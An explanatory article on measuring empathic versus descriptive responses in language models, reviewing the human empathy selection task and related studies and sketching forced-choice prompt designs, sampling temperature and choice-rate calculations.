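# Measuring empathic tone and its consistency in language model responses

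## Empathic responses, descriptive responses and the choice between them

A large language model, such as the one behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, is a computer program that continues text piece by piece, for example by answering a question. People use these programs for help with personal troubles as well as homework, and researchers have begun to study how empathic the answers are and whether they stay that way from one request to the next. One method is to have the model choose between an empathic and a descriptive way of responding to a person, and count how often it chooses the empathic one. This method comes from the empathy selection task, which psychologists built in 2019 to test whether people avoid empathy. Some of those psychologists later tried the task informally on ChatGPT.

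Suppose a user writes that their dog died this morning and they have to leave for work in an hour. A model might reply, "I'm so sorry. Losing your dog and then having to act as if this were an ordinary day sounds really hard." It might instead reply, "Your dog died this morning. You are due at work today." Or it might reply, "Message your manager now and ask for the day off. If that isn't possible, ask whether your vet can look after the body until this evening."

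The reply that begins "I'm so sorry" is an empathic response, meaning one that expresses sharing, understanding or caring about a person's feelings. It responds to the strain of working a normal day while grieving, which the user never spelled out. The reply that repeats the two facts is a descriptive response, meaning one that reports outward facts about a person or situation and stays detached from the feelings. It is neither false nor rude, and a stranger could verify all of it. The advice about the manager and the vet fits neither category because it deals with what the user should do next. A test that offers only these two options leaves out such advice, although many people in that position might want it most.

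### The parts of empathy

Psychologists disagree about how to define empathy, but most definitions share a few components. *The Experience of Empathy in Everyday Life* (Depow, Francis and Inzlicht, 2021) describes it as understanding, sharing and caring about other people's emotions. Understanding, also called perspective taking or cognitive empathy, means working out how another person sees and feels about their situation. Sharing means feeling some of what the person feels. Caring, or compassion, means being concerned for the person and wanting to help.

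Depow and his co-authors asked 246 US adults seven times a day for a week about any empathy they had felt in the previous 15 minutes. The three parts usually occurred together. This finding is based on people's reports of their own experience and may not hold for written text, where a writer can easily express one part without the others. "My heart sank when I read that" expresses sharing, "It must feel strange to put on your work clothes today" understanding, and "I hope someone there is gentle with you" caring. Any of the three would make a reply to the dog's owner empathic under the definition above.

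But a reply can express strong feeling without being empathic. *What is Sympathy* distinguishes affective empathy, in which someone feels what another person feels while staying aware that the feeling is the other's, from personal distress, in which someone becomes upset at another's suffering. "That has completely ruined my morning" expresses personal distress, and it leaves the dog's owner to comfort whoever said it.

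### Expressed empathy and felt empathy

All of these definitions were first meant to describe what happens inside a person, but a test of a language model can examine only the text. Felt empathy is the experience itself, and expressed empathy is the wording that conveys it, whether or not the writer has that experience. People can also express empathy without feeling it, as they may when writing a condolence card to a distant colleague.

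Tests that count a model's choices or score its replies measure expressed empathy. For this reason, Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues used the neutral phrase "expressions of empathy" in *In praise of empathic AI* (2024) and did not argue about whether a machine can be empathic. When they talked with ChatGPT, it produced words of sorrow at their worries and joy at their successes, along with an explicit statement that it cannot share feelings as humans do. Someone studying expressed empathy can record both outputs without having to decide which to believe, as a study of felt empathy would require.

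Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, take the same approach for a different reason. Psychological theories mostly define empathy by the capacities of the person who empathises, and some scholars conclude that a system without emotions cannot be empathic. Yet people keep rating replies from language models as more empathic than replies from humans. The raters must be responding to something in the language, so the researchers sorted the phrases in supportive replies into ten "tactics" and tied each tactic to a part of empathy. "I'm so sorry to hear that" falls under sharing, "I'm hearing that you feel overwhelmed" under perspective taking, and an offer to talk under concern.

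Some studies confuse feeling empathy with expressing it. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) compared language models with people on several psychological tests. The models showed strengths in cognitive empathy but scored significantly below people on affective empathy, which the study measured with the TEQ, a questionnaire that asks people to describe their own reactions to others. The study takes this gap as a sign that models lack genuine emotional experience. They may well lack it, but the questionnaire cannot show that, because a model trained to deny having feelings would score low whether or not it had them. *Distilling Empathy from Large Language Models* (2025) uses a prompt that defines affective empathy as the ability to experience another person's emotions and then asks a model to improve a short written reply along that dimension, although rewriting a reply can change only what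 it expresses.

Developers have to decide how far a model's expressions of empathy may go. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how its models should behave, includes sample replies marked as acceptable or not. In one sample, a user mentions feeling a bit sad and asks how the assistant is doing. OpenAI rejects a reply in which the assistant claims that cosmic rays have been getting it down too, as "Pretending to have feelings." It also rejects a flat statement that the assistant is a language model without feelings, as "Not natural or empathetic." In the reply it accepts, the assistant says it is sorry the user is feeling down and offers to talk or provide a distraction. OpenAI is asking models to express empathy without claiming to feel it, and a reply only has to express empathy to count as an "empathic response."

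### Hard cases

Suppose the model answers the dog's owner with "You are describing grief." This is probably accurate, but it treats the feeling as a label, much as a doctor might note a symptom. Under the definitions above, it is a descriptive response because it stays detached, though a reasonable person could disagree. *To empathize with a group or an individual* describes cognitive empathy as identifying and understanding another person's feelings from an objective stance, and by that description, correctly naming the grief is already part of empathy.

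The human experiments also had trouble separating empathic from descriptive responses. *Empathy Is Hard Work*, by Cameron, Hutcherson and colleagues, introduced the empathy selection task. In one of its studies, both options asked for three words about the emotion of a person in a photograph. The detached option told participants to focus on the facial expression from outside, and the empathic option told them to share the person's inner experience. Someone looking at an angry face could write "angry, tense, furious" under either instruction, because the instructions differed in what participants were asked to do mentally. Applying that distinction to a model would assume that it can share an inner experience, which is in dispute, so a test for models has to separate the options by their wording. A test that uses "You are describing grief" as the descriptive option compares warm talk about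 feelings with cool talk about feelings, whereas one that uses "Your dog died this morning" compares talk about feelings with silence about them. The two tests could give quite different counts.

In another sample from the Model Spec, a user whose father died last year fears that friends are tired of hearing about it. The accepted and rejected replies both open with "I'm so sorry to hear about the loss of your dad." The rejected one then tells the user that the friends probably are tired of it, and that the choice is between dwelling on the death and moving forward. OpenAI marks it as ignoring the user's emotional state. Whether a response is empathic depends on the whole reply, so software that only searched for condolences could miss the difference between these two.

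The advice to message the manager doesn't mention feelings, but it may still be the kindest of the three replies to someone with an hour to spare. Compassion includes wanting to help, so Gueorguieva and colleagues count advice and offers of assistance among their empathic tactics. The narrower definition used for a choice between two options excludes such advice unless the reply also addresses the feeling. This makes the options easier to tell apart but misses care expressed only through practical help. A high count of empathic choices therefore doesn't prove that the replies are good. When a user in the Model Spec complains of being bad at drawing faces, OpenAI accepts a reply that acknowledges the difficulty and suggests exercises, and rejects cheerful reassurance as unhelpful.

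Readers may take a longer answer as a sign of effort or concern, so six sentences about the dog can seem warmer than one, even if the extra five only restate the facts. Under the definitions, those extra sentences add description but no empathy.

### Prompts, runs and temperature

A prompt is the whole text that a model receives before it answers. In a test, it contains the scenario (the person or situation described), the instructions, the options and sometimes developer instructions that an ordinary user never sees. The same scenario can appear in many prompt variants, which word the same question differently, such as "Which reply would you give?" and "Choose A or B".

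A run is one request to the model with a given prompt, made with no memory of earlier requests. A researcher who sends the dog prompt ten times, each time in a new conversation, has made ten runs. Asking ten times within one conversation is a different procedure, because the earlier answers become part of the text that the model continues.

A language model can give a different answer each time it receives the same prompt. At each step, it computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next and converts the scores into probabilities. The software then usually draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. An early difference can lead to larger ones, so a reply that begins with "I'm" will probably continue differently from one that begins with "Your".

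Sampling temperature is a setting that controls how much chance enters the draw. The software divides the scores by the temperature before it turns them into probabilities, so a low temperature widens the gap between likely and unlikely tokens and a high one narrows it. Take the simplest case, in which the model must answer with the single letter A (empathic) or B (descriptive). If the score for A exceeds the score for B by d, and the temperature is T, the probability of A is

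p(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)).

When d is 1, the model answers A in about 73% of runs at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the share approaches 100%. In this simple case, changing the temperature cannot switch the model's preference from A to B, but it can make a slight preference look absolute. Ten identical answers at a temperature near zero may come from a model for which the two options are almost equally likely at a temperature of 1.

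Some services do not let the user set the temperature. Even at a temperature of zero, answers can differ, because small rounding differences in the provider's computers can change the choice between two almost equally likely options. Many recent models also write out reasoning before they answer, so their answers depend on more random choices than the formula accounts for.

### The count

The simplest version of the test uses one scenario and two options. The researcher describes the dog's owner in a prompt and asks the model to choose between responding to the owner's feelings and describing the outward facts. The model outputs a letter, which the researcher records before moving on to the next run or scenario. This is a forced choice, a question that allows only the given options. "Choice" here means only that the output names one of the two options.

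The choice rate is the share of valid choices in which the model takes the empathic option:

choice rate = empathic choices / (empathic choices + descriptive choices).

In a hypothetical test, a model answers 20 scenarios five times each, for 100 runs. It chooses the empathic option 62 times and the descriptive option 33 times, and in the other five runs it names both options or gives advice about the vet. The choice rate excludes these five invalid answers, so it is 62 out of 95, or about 65%. A careful researcher also reports the number of invalid answers, because if there had been 50, the rate would describe only half of the runs.

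The count also doesn't measure the degree of empathy. *How Individual Differences in Empathy Predict Moments of Empathy in Everyday Life* distinguishes whether people empathise from how much they do, and a forced choice measures only whether they do. A model may choose the empathic option every time yet write weak condolences, or write very good ones when asked but seldom choose that option unasked.

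The 65% is based on 95 answers, each partly a matter of chance, so another hundred requests could easily have produced 60% or 70%. The model might lean towards empathy to about the same degree in every scenario, or it might choose the empathic option every time in 13 scenarios and never in the other seven, since both patterns give 65%. The figure might also change if the researcher reworded the question or swapped the order of the options.

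A model's rate of choosing the empathic option is harder to interpret. It could reflect deliberate design, since OpenAI asks in the Model Spec for an assistant that takes "a thoughtful and empathetic approach". It could also reflect a prompt that makes the empathic option look like the expected answer. Cameron and colleagues found that people's avoidance of the empathic option was associated with a sense that empathy was hard work. We can't assume that a language model finds either option more tiring to choose, so a model and a group of people may have the same choice rate for unrelated reasons.

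## How the empathy selection task works in people

Cameron and colleagues designed the empathy selection task to observe people deciding whether to empathise. Most earlier work measured how much empathy people showed once they were in a situation that called for it. But people also control which situations they enter, for instance by avoiding someone collecting for charity or changing the channel when an appeal comes on. The task presents that decision as a repeated choice between two decks of cards. Its format comes from older experiments on mental effort, in which people repeatedly chose between an easier and a harder task.

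### From one trial to three emotion words

In Study 1, 56 adults from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, each made 40 choices between a red deck on the left labeled "Describe" and a blue deck on the right labeled "Feel". After each choice, they saw a photograph of a child refugee with instructions. If they had chosen "Feel", they were instructed to try to feel what the child was feeling and to write one sentence about the child's experiences and feelings. If they had chosen "Describe", they were instructed to focus objectively on the child's appearance and to write one sentence giving the child's age and gender. They could not submit an answer until ten seconds had passed, which prevented them from rushing through the task with short answers.

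Participants chose "Feel" in 33% of trials, but avoidance of empathy was not the only possible explanation. The decks never swapped places, so a habit of clicking on the left could have produced the same result, and the word "Feel" might have put people off. Study 2 removed the labels, and the rate was even lower, at 26%. Study 11 randomized the positions of its decks and also found avoidance.

A harder objection was that people might have been avoiding the writing rather than the empathy, since describing a child's inner life in a sentence takes more thought than stating the child's age and gender. Study 3, which showed angry adults, therefore asked for three emotion words in both decks and varied only the instruction to share the emotion. The 196 participants chose the empathy deck 41% of the time, which is closer to half than in the first two studies.

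### The test against chance

Each participant contributes one number to the analysis, their choice rate. Someone with no preference should end up near 50%, so the researchers tested whether the average differed from 0.5 by more than chance would explain:

t = (M − 0.5) / (s / √n),

where M is the average choice rate, s is the standard deviation (a measure of how widely participants differ) and n is the number of participants. In Study 1, M was 0.33, s was 0.27 and n was 56, which gives a t of about −4.7. A value that far from zero would be very rare if people had no preference. Note that n is 56 and not 2,240, the total number of choices, because forty choices by one person are not forty independent pieces of evidence about people in general.

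The researchers measured the size of the avoidance with Hedges' g, which gives the distance between the average and 50% in standard deviations, with a small correction for sample size. Negative values mean people avoided the empathy deck.

| Study | People | What they chose between | Empathy choices | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | A sentence on a refugee child's feelings, or on age and gender | 33% | −0.62 |
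| 2 | 47 | The same, with unlabelled decks | 26% | −0.95 |
| 3 | 196 | Three emotion words, with or without sharing the emotion | 41% | −0.30 |
| 4 | 193 | As in Study 1, with angry or happy adults | 38% | −0.42 |
| 5 | 206 | As in Study 4, with unlabelled decks | 34% | −0.61 |
| 6 | 50 | As in Study 3, with sad or happy faces visible before the choice | 38% | −0.34 |
| 7 | 91 | Judging another person's reaction to a picture, or one's own | 30% | −1.01 |
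| 8 | 87 | As in Study 7 | 34% | −0.90 |
| 9 | 41 | Three words on feelings or on looks, after discouraging feedback about empathy | 22% | −1.06 |
| 10 | 44 | As in Study 9 | 33% | −0.69 |
| 11 | 193 | Empathising for ten seconds, or for three | 38% | −0.46 |

A meta-analysis pooling the results of several studies gave an overall effect of −0.64 (95% confidence interval −0.79 to −0.49). Across all 1,204 participants, the average choice rate was 35.5%. Studies 9 and 10 also had groups who received encouraging feedback, but the researchers left these groups out of the pooled figure because they expected no avoidance there. Including them would raise the average by only about one percentage point.

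The average covers different kinds of choice, however. In Studies 7 and 8 the alternative to empathy was attending to one's own feelings, and in Study 11 both decks required empathy. The other eight studies compared empathy with detached description. Of those eight, Studies 3 and 6 matched the writing most closely, and their effects were about half the pooled size. Their photographs also differed from those in Studies 1 and 2, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the writing. The finding that people choose empathy about a third of the time therefore depends on what the other deck required.

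People also differed widely in how often they chose empathy. The standard deviation over all participants was nearly 27 percentage points, so a person one standard deviation above the average took the empathy deck in about 62% of trials. The odds of choosing empathy fell by about 2% with each trial, which over 40 trials would cut them by more than half. The researchers took this as a sign that effort feels more burdensome the longer it lasts.

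### Why a refusal might mean something

Participants in these studies could choose either deck on every trial, and neither choice cost them money or led to a request for help. If they still chose the empathy deck less often, they presumably wanted it less. Cameron and colleagues argue that this is because empathising takes mental effort. On this view, people weigh what they would gain from empathy against how hard it feels, and they have little to gain from empathising with a stranger in a photograph.

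The count shows only which deck people prefer. To see whether this preference was related to how demanding people found the task, the researchers had participants rate each deck on the NASA Task Load Index, a workload questionnaire. People rated the empathy deck as more effortful (g = 0.56) and more unpleasant (g = 0.37), and felt less successful at it (g = −0.54). Those who saw a larger difference in effort chose empathy less often, with a correlation of −0.23, and the correlation for unpleasantness was the same. Felt success, which the researchers call efficacy, had a stronger correlation with choosing empathy, at 0.39. Efficacy still accounts for only about 15% of the differences between people in how often they chose empathy, and effort accounts for about 5%.

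Several of the other studies tested rival explanations. Studies 4 to 6 found no significant difference in how often people chose empathy for positive and negative faces, which suggests they weren't only protecting themselves from distress. In Studies 7 and 8, people preferred dealing with their own feelings to dealing with someone else's, which suggests they didn't simply dislike dealing with emotions of any kind. Study 5 measured the reluctance in money. Participants chose between a hypothetical $2 for an empathy trial and a smaller, adjustable sum for a description trial. On average, they were indifferent when description paid $1.61, so empathy "cost" them 39 cents. People for whom empathy cost more chose it less often.

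Study 11 tested whether people avoid empathy because of the effort it takes. Participants could empathise with a refugee child for ten seconds or for three, and they chose the longer option 38% of the time. They rated it as more effortful, though no more unpleasant. This design avoids comparing empathy with some other activity, but the longer option also made the trial longer, so participants may have chosen the shorter one just to finish sooner. Those who more often chose the longer option tended to say they would give more to a children's charity (a correlation of 0.32), although this donation was hypothetical too.

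### Making people feel good at empathy

Participants gave all of those ratings after making their choices, so the choices could have produced the ratings. Someone who had picked "Describe" thirty times might conclude that feeling must have been hard. Studies 9 and 10 avoided this problem by changing people's sense of efficacy before they chose.

Participants practised both decks and received feedback that depended on their group. Those in the low-efficacy group were told that they did better than 95% of other people at description but only 50% at empathy, and that half of their empathy answers were wrong. The high-efficacy group got the reverse. Everyone then made 24 choices without feedback. The low-efficacy groups chose empathy 22% of the time in Study 9 and 33% in Study 10, compared with 48% and 51% in the high-efficacy groups. The encouraging feedback also made empathy seem less effortful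 and less unpleasant.

This is the best evidence in the paper that how hard empathy feels affects whether people choose it, because the researchers assigned people to the groups instead of just observing who found empathy hard. It has two weaknesses. There was no group without feedback, so some of the gap may come from discouraging one group rather than encouraging the other; the 22% in Study 9 is the lowest rate in the series. The feedback also changed the relative appeal of the two decks, making description look worse whenever it made empathy look better.

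The high-efficacy groups had just learned that they were outstanding at empathy and mediocre at description, yet they still split their choices evenly between the two decks. If felt efficacy were all that mattered, they should have preferred the empathy deck.

In one supplementary study, participants read short written vignettes about good or bad events instead of viewing photographs without context, as in the main studies. They preferred empathy to detachment, reversing the main finding. They also felt more successful at empathising than at staying objective, so the link between perceived difficulty and choice still held. Cameron and colleagues suggest that extra detail may make empathy easier or more rewarding, but they leave the question open. A purely written test for a language model would be more like this study than like the eleven main ones.

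### When description gets harder

The photographs in *Empathy Is Hard Work* showed one person at a time. *To empathize with a group or an individual* (2025) had 296 US adults make 20 choices about pictures of single people and 20 about pictures of groups. For each choice, participants picked between two decks. The "Feel" deck asked for three keywords about inner states, and the other asked for three about outward features. Participants had to spend at least eight seconds on each picture. They chose "Feel" in 34% of trials with individuals, very close to the 2019 average, and in 53% of trials with groups.

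The evidence for that small majority is weak. Its p-value, the probability of a result at least this far from 50% if people had no preference, is 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The t value reported with it, 1.2, is too small to give that p-value, but the reported effect size fits the p-value, so the t value is probably a misprint. The evidence for the 19-point gap between individuals and groups is much stronger.

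Participants rated "Feel" as more effortful than "Describe" for both individuals and groups, yet for groups they still chose it more often. This seems to conflict with the idea that people avoid empathy because it takes effort, but the difference in effort between the two tasks was much smaller for groups. On a five-point scale, the effort rating for feeling barely changed, from 3.56 with an individual to 3.46 with a group, while the rating for describing rose from 2.74 to 3.30. Finding three words for one neutral face is easier than finding three that cover a crowd. Participants also felt clearly more successful at describing individuals than at feeling with them, but about equally successful at the two tasks for groups.

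Empathy became more popular without becoming much easier, because the alternative, description, became harder. Cameron and colleagues had predicted that people would avoid empathy less when the alternatives are demanding too. That prediction would fit an even split, but a majority for the more effortful empathy deck needs a further explanation, such as greater interest in groups or the clues that body language gives. The pictures also differed in more than the number of people, since the groups appeared full-length with more varied expressions and the individuals appeared in neutral headshots. The study correlated the ratings with one another, not with people's choices, so it can't show that those who found description hardest were the ones who switched.

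### Patients with brain damage

If people avoid empathy because they find it demanding, those who find it less demanding should choose it more. *Empathy motivation is preserved following amygdala damage* (Scheffer, Reber and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this in 21 patients with damage to the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain that helps people to recognise fear. Patients with this damage tend to approach strangers more readily than others do, and the researchers expected them to find empathy less demanding and to choose it more. They compared them with 22 patients who had damage elsewhere in the brain and 24 healthy people, using the original choice between "Feel" and "Describe" with pictures of children.

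As expected, the amygdala patients found "Feel" no more unpleasant than "Describe", while both comparison groups found it clearly more unpleasant. But the patients chose "Feel" 43% of the time, which was not significantly different from the other groups. The healthy participants rated "Feel" as more effortful and more unpleasant, and chose it in 52% of trials.

Later that year, *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* (Scheffer, Reber and colleagues, 2026), a study from the same larger project, reported on 13 patients with damage to a region at the front of the brain that helps people weigh value when they decide. The researchers expected these patients to avoid empathy more than others, but again the groups did not differ significantly. The table shows the effort ratings and choice rates. "Extra effort" is the average rating for "Feel" minus that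 for "Describe".

| Study | Participants or pictures | Extra effort of "Feel" | Chose "Feel" |
|---|---|---|---|
| *To empathize with a group or an individual* | Pictures of individuals | 0.82 | 34% |
| | Pictures of groups | 0.16 | 53% |
| Scheffer and colleagues, amygdala | Amygdala damage | 0.30 | 43% |
| | Other brain damage | 0.65 | 39% |
| | Healthy | 0.88 | 52% |
| Scheffer and colleagues, prefrontal cortex | Prefrontal damage | 0.42 | 47% |
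| | Other brain damage | 0.12 | 44% |
| | Healthy | 1.16 | 37% |

If people avoid empathy because it takes extra effort, they should choose it less often as that effort rises. The comparison of individuals with groups fits this pattern. The prefrontal study roughly fits it too, since the healthy participants felt the largest difference in effort and chose empathy least often. The amygdala study does not fit, because the group that reported the most extra effort also chose empathy most often.

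Within the groups, too, cost ratings predicted participants' choices poorly. In the amygdala study, Scheffer and colleagues report nine correlations between cost ratings and choices of "Feel", three for each group. Only one was statistically significant. Patients with other brain damage chose "Feel" less if they found it more unpleasant. In the prefrontal study, the correlation between extra effort and choosing "Feel" was 0.17 across all participants, whereas the theory predicts a negative correlation.

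The correlation results are weak evidence. Scheffer and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 120 participants to detect a medium-sized correlation, and they had about 40. The 2019 correlation for effort was smaller than medium, so a study of this size would usually miss it. The 52% among healthy participants is harder to dismiss, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 60% and excludes the 2019 average. Scheffer and colleagues point out that this sample was older than earlier ones and was tested in a different place. Age is not a very satisfying explanation, because the healthy group in the prefrontal study was older still, at about 66 on average, and chose empathy only 37% of the time. That figure is rough, though, because the group had only 16 people.

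The evidence supports a weaker form of the explanation that people avoid empathy because it is hard or unpleasant. People usually rate empathising with a stranger as harder than describing one, and the efficacy experiments give good reason to think that changing the perceived difficulty changes the choice. But how often a person chooses empathy doesn't measure how hard or unpleasant they find it. Some people find it hard and choose it anyway, and others choose it less than half the time even though they don't find it unpleasant.

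Scheffer and colleagues note that a choice between two decks can't show whether people were drawn to one or reluctant to choose the other. When people chose "Feel" for groups, they may have wanted to empathise with the group or only to avoid describing it. The researchers suggest separating these motives by offering each deck on its own and letting people accept or refuse it.

It is also unclear how general a tendency the task measures. Both patient studies included a second version, like the one in Studies 7 and 8, in which people judged either their own reaction to a picture or another person's. If both versions measured one underlying willingness to empathise, people who scored high on one should have scored high on the other. The correlation between scores was 0.39 in the prefrontal study and 0.01 in the amygdala study.

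### Choosing a source of empathy and rating the reply

*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reversed the task by letting participants choose whose empathy to receive. Participants imagined themselves in a painful situation, such as arriving to tell their father how much they cared about him and finding that he had died in his sleep. They then picked a deck labelled "HUMAN" or "AI", read a reply that actually came from that source, and rated it on statements such as "Reading this response makes me feel comforted."

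In the first study, 152 people chose the human deck in 57.1% of trials. In the next three studies, each with between 148 and 196 participants, the figures were 57.8%, 62.1% and 58.4%. The preference was modest, and a quarter of the people in the first study chose AI most of the time. Participants in all four studies nevertheless rated the AI replies higher. On a seven-point scale, the difference was about 0.9 points in the first study and 0.8 in the second. In the second study, undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies and ChatGPT wrote the AI replies.

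The third study used better human writing, including replies from trained crisis responders. The AI advantage shrank to about 0.2 points, and people chose humans more often than in any of the other studies. The situations also differed, so the better writing may not be the only reason. In the fourth study, participants described six events from their own lives, chose a human or an AI for each, and later received replies to up to two of them. They still preferred humans but rated the AI replies higher, by about 0.26 points.

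The same people can therefore choose one source more often but rate the other's replies higher. Participants chose using only the label and whatever they remembered of earlier replies, whereas they rated a text they had in front of them. Someone may want comfort from a person because it comes from a person, even if a machine writes a slightly better paragraph. Wenger and colleagues also suggest that the choices may reflect a general dislike of relying on algorithms, rather than anything specific to empathy.

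The ratings need careful interpretation because people rated only replies from the source they had just chosen. The AI ratings come only from times when people chose an AI reply, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated an AI reply after choosing a human. Participants also knew whether a human or an AI had written each reply. In earlier experiments that Wenger and colleagues review, people rated the same text lower when it was labeled as AI-written, so the labels probably lowered the AI ratings here.

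As recipients in these studies, participants gave higher ratings to replies that seemed to have taken more effort. This link was stronger for human replies than for AI ones in the second and third studies. Participants also judged that the AI had put in more effort than the humans. Wenger and colleagues are unsure how to interpret this, but suggest that some participants may have answered as if a person had written the AI's replies.

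## Adapting the task to a language model

Inzlicht and colleagues tested the ChatGPT of 2023 with prompts modelled on classic empathy experiments and reported four differences from people. ChatGPT did not tend to avoid expressing empathy for strangers. Its expressions of empathy did not decline over time, whereas people grow tired and become reluctant. It expressed empathy equally for different groups, whereas people often empathise more readily with their own ethnic, racial or religious group. People also sometimes unfairly favour a person they empathise with, for instance by moving one sick child up a waiting list past others. ChatGPT did not favour a person for whom it had expressed empathy, and cited norms of fairness to explain its reluctance.

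The article's main text gives no choice rates, number of trials or model version, and refers readers to an online supplement for the tests. Without a rate, "does not tend to avoid" could mean that ChatGPT took the empathic option in 55% of trials or in all of them. The claim about tiredness also depends on the procedure, since separate runs cannot show fatigue. Inzlicht and colleagues offered these results as a suggestion, in one paragraph of an essay about whether empathic AI could do good. The tests used a system that OpenAI has since replaced several times, and there seems to be no published rerun on a model from 2025 or 2026.

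*Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups* (2025) is the closest later test of the claim about groups. The researchers described an emotional situation, such as a job rejection, and specified the race, nationality or religion of the person in it and of an onlooker. The models predicted how intense the emotion was, and their predictions depended on whether the two people belonged to the same group. This doesn't refute the 2024 claim, because a model could predict that people empathise unequally and still write equally warm replies to everyone. In another study, described by UC Santa Cruz (2025), people and OpenAI's GPT-4o read short true stories and rated their empathy for each from one to five. Neither study gave the model a choice between empathy and description.

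### What carries over from the human task

Replacing the photographs with text changes the descriptive option more than the empathic one. Someone looking at a photograph of a child has to find words for what they see. A written scenario is already a description, so a model can choose the descriptive option and simply repeat the text, but to choose the empathic option it still has to work out how the person feels. A researcher could show photographs to a model that accepts images, but would have to check that the model had read the faces correctly.

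The ten-second minimum serves no purpose with a model, because answering quickly doesn't save it any effort. The study in which people chose between empathising for three seconds and for ten has no direct equivalent either. A researcher could offer a choice between writing 30 and 100 empathic words, but we can't assume that the extra words are a burden to a model, even though they use more of the provider's computing.

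"Try to feel what this person is feeling" is a reasonable instruction for a person, but a model may answer it with a disclaimer, as ChatGPT did, or choose "Describe" because it was trained to deny having feelings. Asking the model to write something that responds to a person's feelings avoids most of this problem, because it can do this without claiming to feel anything.

The deck labels are harder to adapt. Cameron and colleagues could remove the words "Feel" and "Describe" because participants learned what each deck contained by choosing from it repeatedly. In a fresh run, a model has no earlier trials to learn from, so the prompt must explain both options. The explanation can easily reveal which answer the researcher expects. A model trained to be helpful might choose the "empathic" option because the word is a compliment, while "detached" is close to a criticism. Letters are safer labels,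 with a plain description of the work beside each one.

The refugee children in the photographs never saw what participants wrote, so choosing "Describe" hurt nobody. A chatbot's reply, however, goes to the person who is upset, and reciting the facts of a bereavement back to them would be strange. If the prompt presents the scenario as a message from a user, a high rate of choosing empathy may show only that the model avoids an obviously bad reply.

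### Choosing a task and then doing it

The closest adaptation gives the model two tasks and asks it to pick one and carry it out. A prompt might read:

> A user writes: "My dog died this morning and I have to leave for work in an hour." Choose one of these tasks and do it.
> A: Write a reply of about 20 words that responds to this person's feelings.
> B: Write a reply of about 20 words that describes this person's circumstances.
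> Put only the letter on the first line, then write the reply.

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, used this format for tasks in general. They wrote 1,305 small tasks, ranging from coding and story writing to counting to a billion, and drew 1,500 random pairs from them. Five models chose from each pair, shown in random order. The prompt told the model to choose one task, give its number and a one-sentence explanation, and then do the task. The software stopped the output just before the model began the task, so the model chose as if the work would follow but never did it.

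In separate sessions, the models rated how motivated they were to do each task, on a scale up to 100. When a model picked the same task both times it saw a pair, it had rated that task about 12 points higher than the other on average. When it switched between the two tasks, the difference in ratings was not significant. The link between ratings and choices varied a lot between models. Each additional 10 points roughly tripled the odds that GPT-4o would choose a task, but raised them by only about 22% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta.

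Nahum and colleagues also tested how easily one sentence could change the models' choice. They added a sentence to one task in each pair that either promised $1,000 or warned of futility. Without that sentence, the models would have chosen the task about half the time.

| Model | Average rating gap between chosen and unchosen task | Chose the task with the $1,000 promise | Chose the task with the futility warning |
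|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.0 | 70.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 8.2 | 83.7% | 13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.2 | 88.0% | 0.7% |
| Mistral-v0.3 7B | 11.1 | 95.1% | 21.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15.9 | 67.9% | 2.4% |

The warning said that the task was "likely too difficult for you" and that the model's effort would make no difference. It resembles the discouraging feedback that Cameron and colleagues gave people about their empathy, but had a much larger effect. Models may have treated the warning as a hint to choose the other task. Either way, one encouraging or discouraging phrase in an empathy test could outweigh any preference the model already had.

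The models also tended to do better on the tasks for which they reported more motivation. In another experiment they carried out the tasks, and ratings given beforehand had an average correlation of 0.33 with GPT-4o's quality scores. Nahum and colleagues conclude that motivation organises the models' behaviour much as it does in people. But the correlation could also arise without anything like motivation, because the list included 70 tasks that a model should refuse and 169 physical ones that it can't do. A model could be expected to rate many of these low and do them badly. The explanations given with the lowest ratings often included words such as "illegal", "unethical" and "capable". Ability can't explain every rating, though, because the models reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, which they can't do. They seem to have answered as an enthusiastic person would.

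None of the pairs offered a choice between an empathic response and a descriptive one, and all five models are now old. The study does show that a model's choices between tasks can be regular enough to agree with its ratings from other sessions. However, an empathy test should let the model finish the task, because a model could choose the descriptive task and then open its reply with condolences. A test that stopped at the choice would record it as descriptive and miss the tone of the reply.

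### Choosing between two finished replies

If the researcher writes both replies, the model can't depart from the option it picked, and the researcher controls every word.

> A user writes: "My dog died this morning and I have to leave for work in an hour." Which reply would you send?
> A: I'm so sorry about your dog. Having to face work so soon afterwards sounds really hard.
> B: Your dog died this morning. It is a working day and you leave in one hour.
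> Answer with one letter.

Each reply has 16 words and two sentences, so length can't explain the choice. But the model is now judging replies instead of writing them. A model might pick the condolence whenever it sees one, yet respond to the same message with a list of tips when writing its own reply.

The two replies also have to differ clearly in empathy. In a follow-up experiment in *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), 150 people compared pairs of conversations about the same trouble, which a language model had scored for empathy. When the scores differed by only one point, people picked the higher-scored conversation 51% of the time. They were judging which conversation was better, but such a small difference would also affect a choice rate. A rate near 50% can mean a model has no preference for empathy, or that one reply is barely more empathic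 than the other. Before using a pair, a researcher should have several people confirm which reply responds to the feelings.

### Reading the probabilities of the labels

Where the provider makes the model's probabilities for A and B as the next token available, one request can replace many runs. The prompt needs to lead straight to the letter:

> A user writes: "My dog died this morning and I have to leave for work in an hour." Which kind of reply would you give?
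> A: one that responds to this person's feelings.
> B: one that describes this person's circumstances.
> Answer with one letter only.

Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.60 and B a probability of 0.24. The remaining 0.16 goes to other tokens, such as the "I" that might begin a disclaimer. Leaving those out, the probability of the empathic option is

0.60 / (0.60 + 0.24) ≈ 0.71.

At a temperature of 1, A should therefore make up about 71% of the valid answers over many runs. The results should also include the 0.16, because if it were 0.95, the two letters would share only 5% of the probability, and their ratio would describe answers the model rarely gives.

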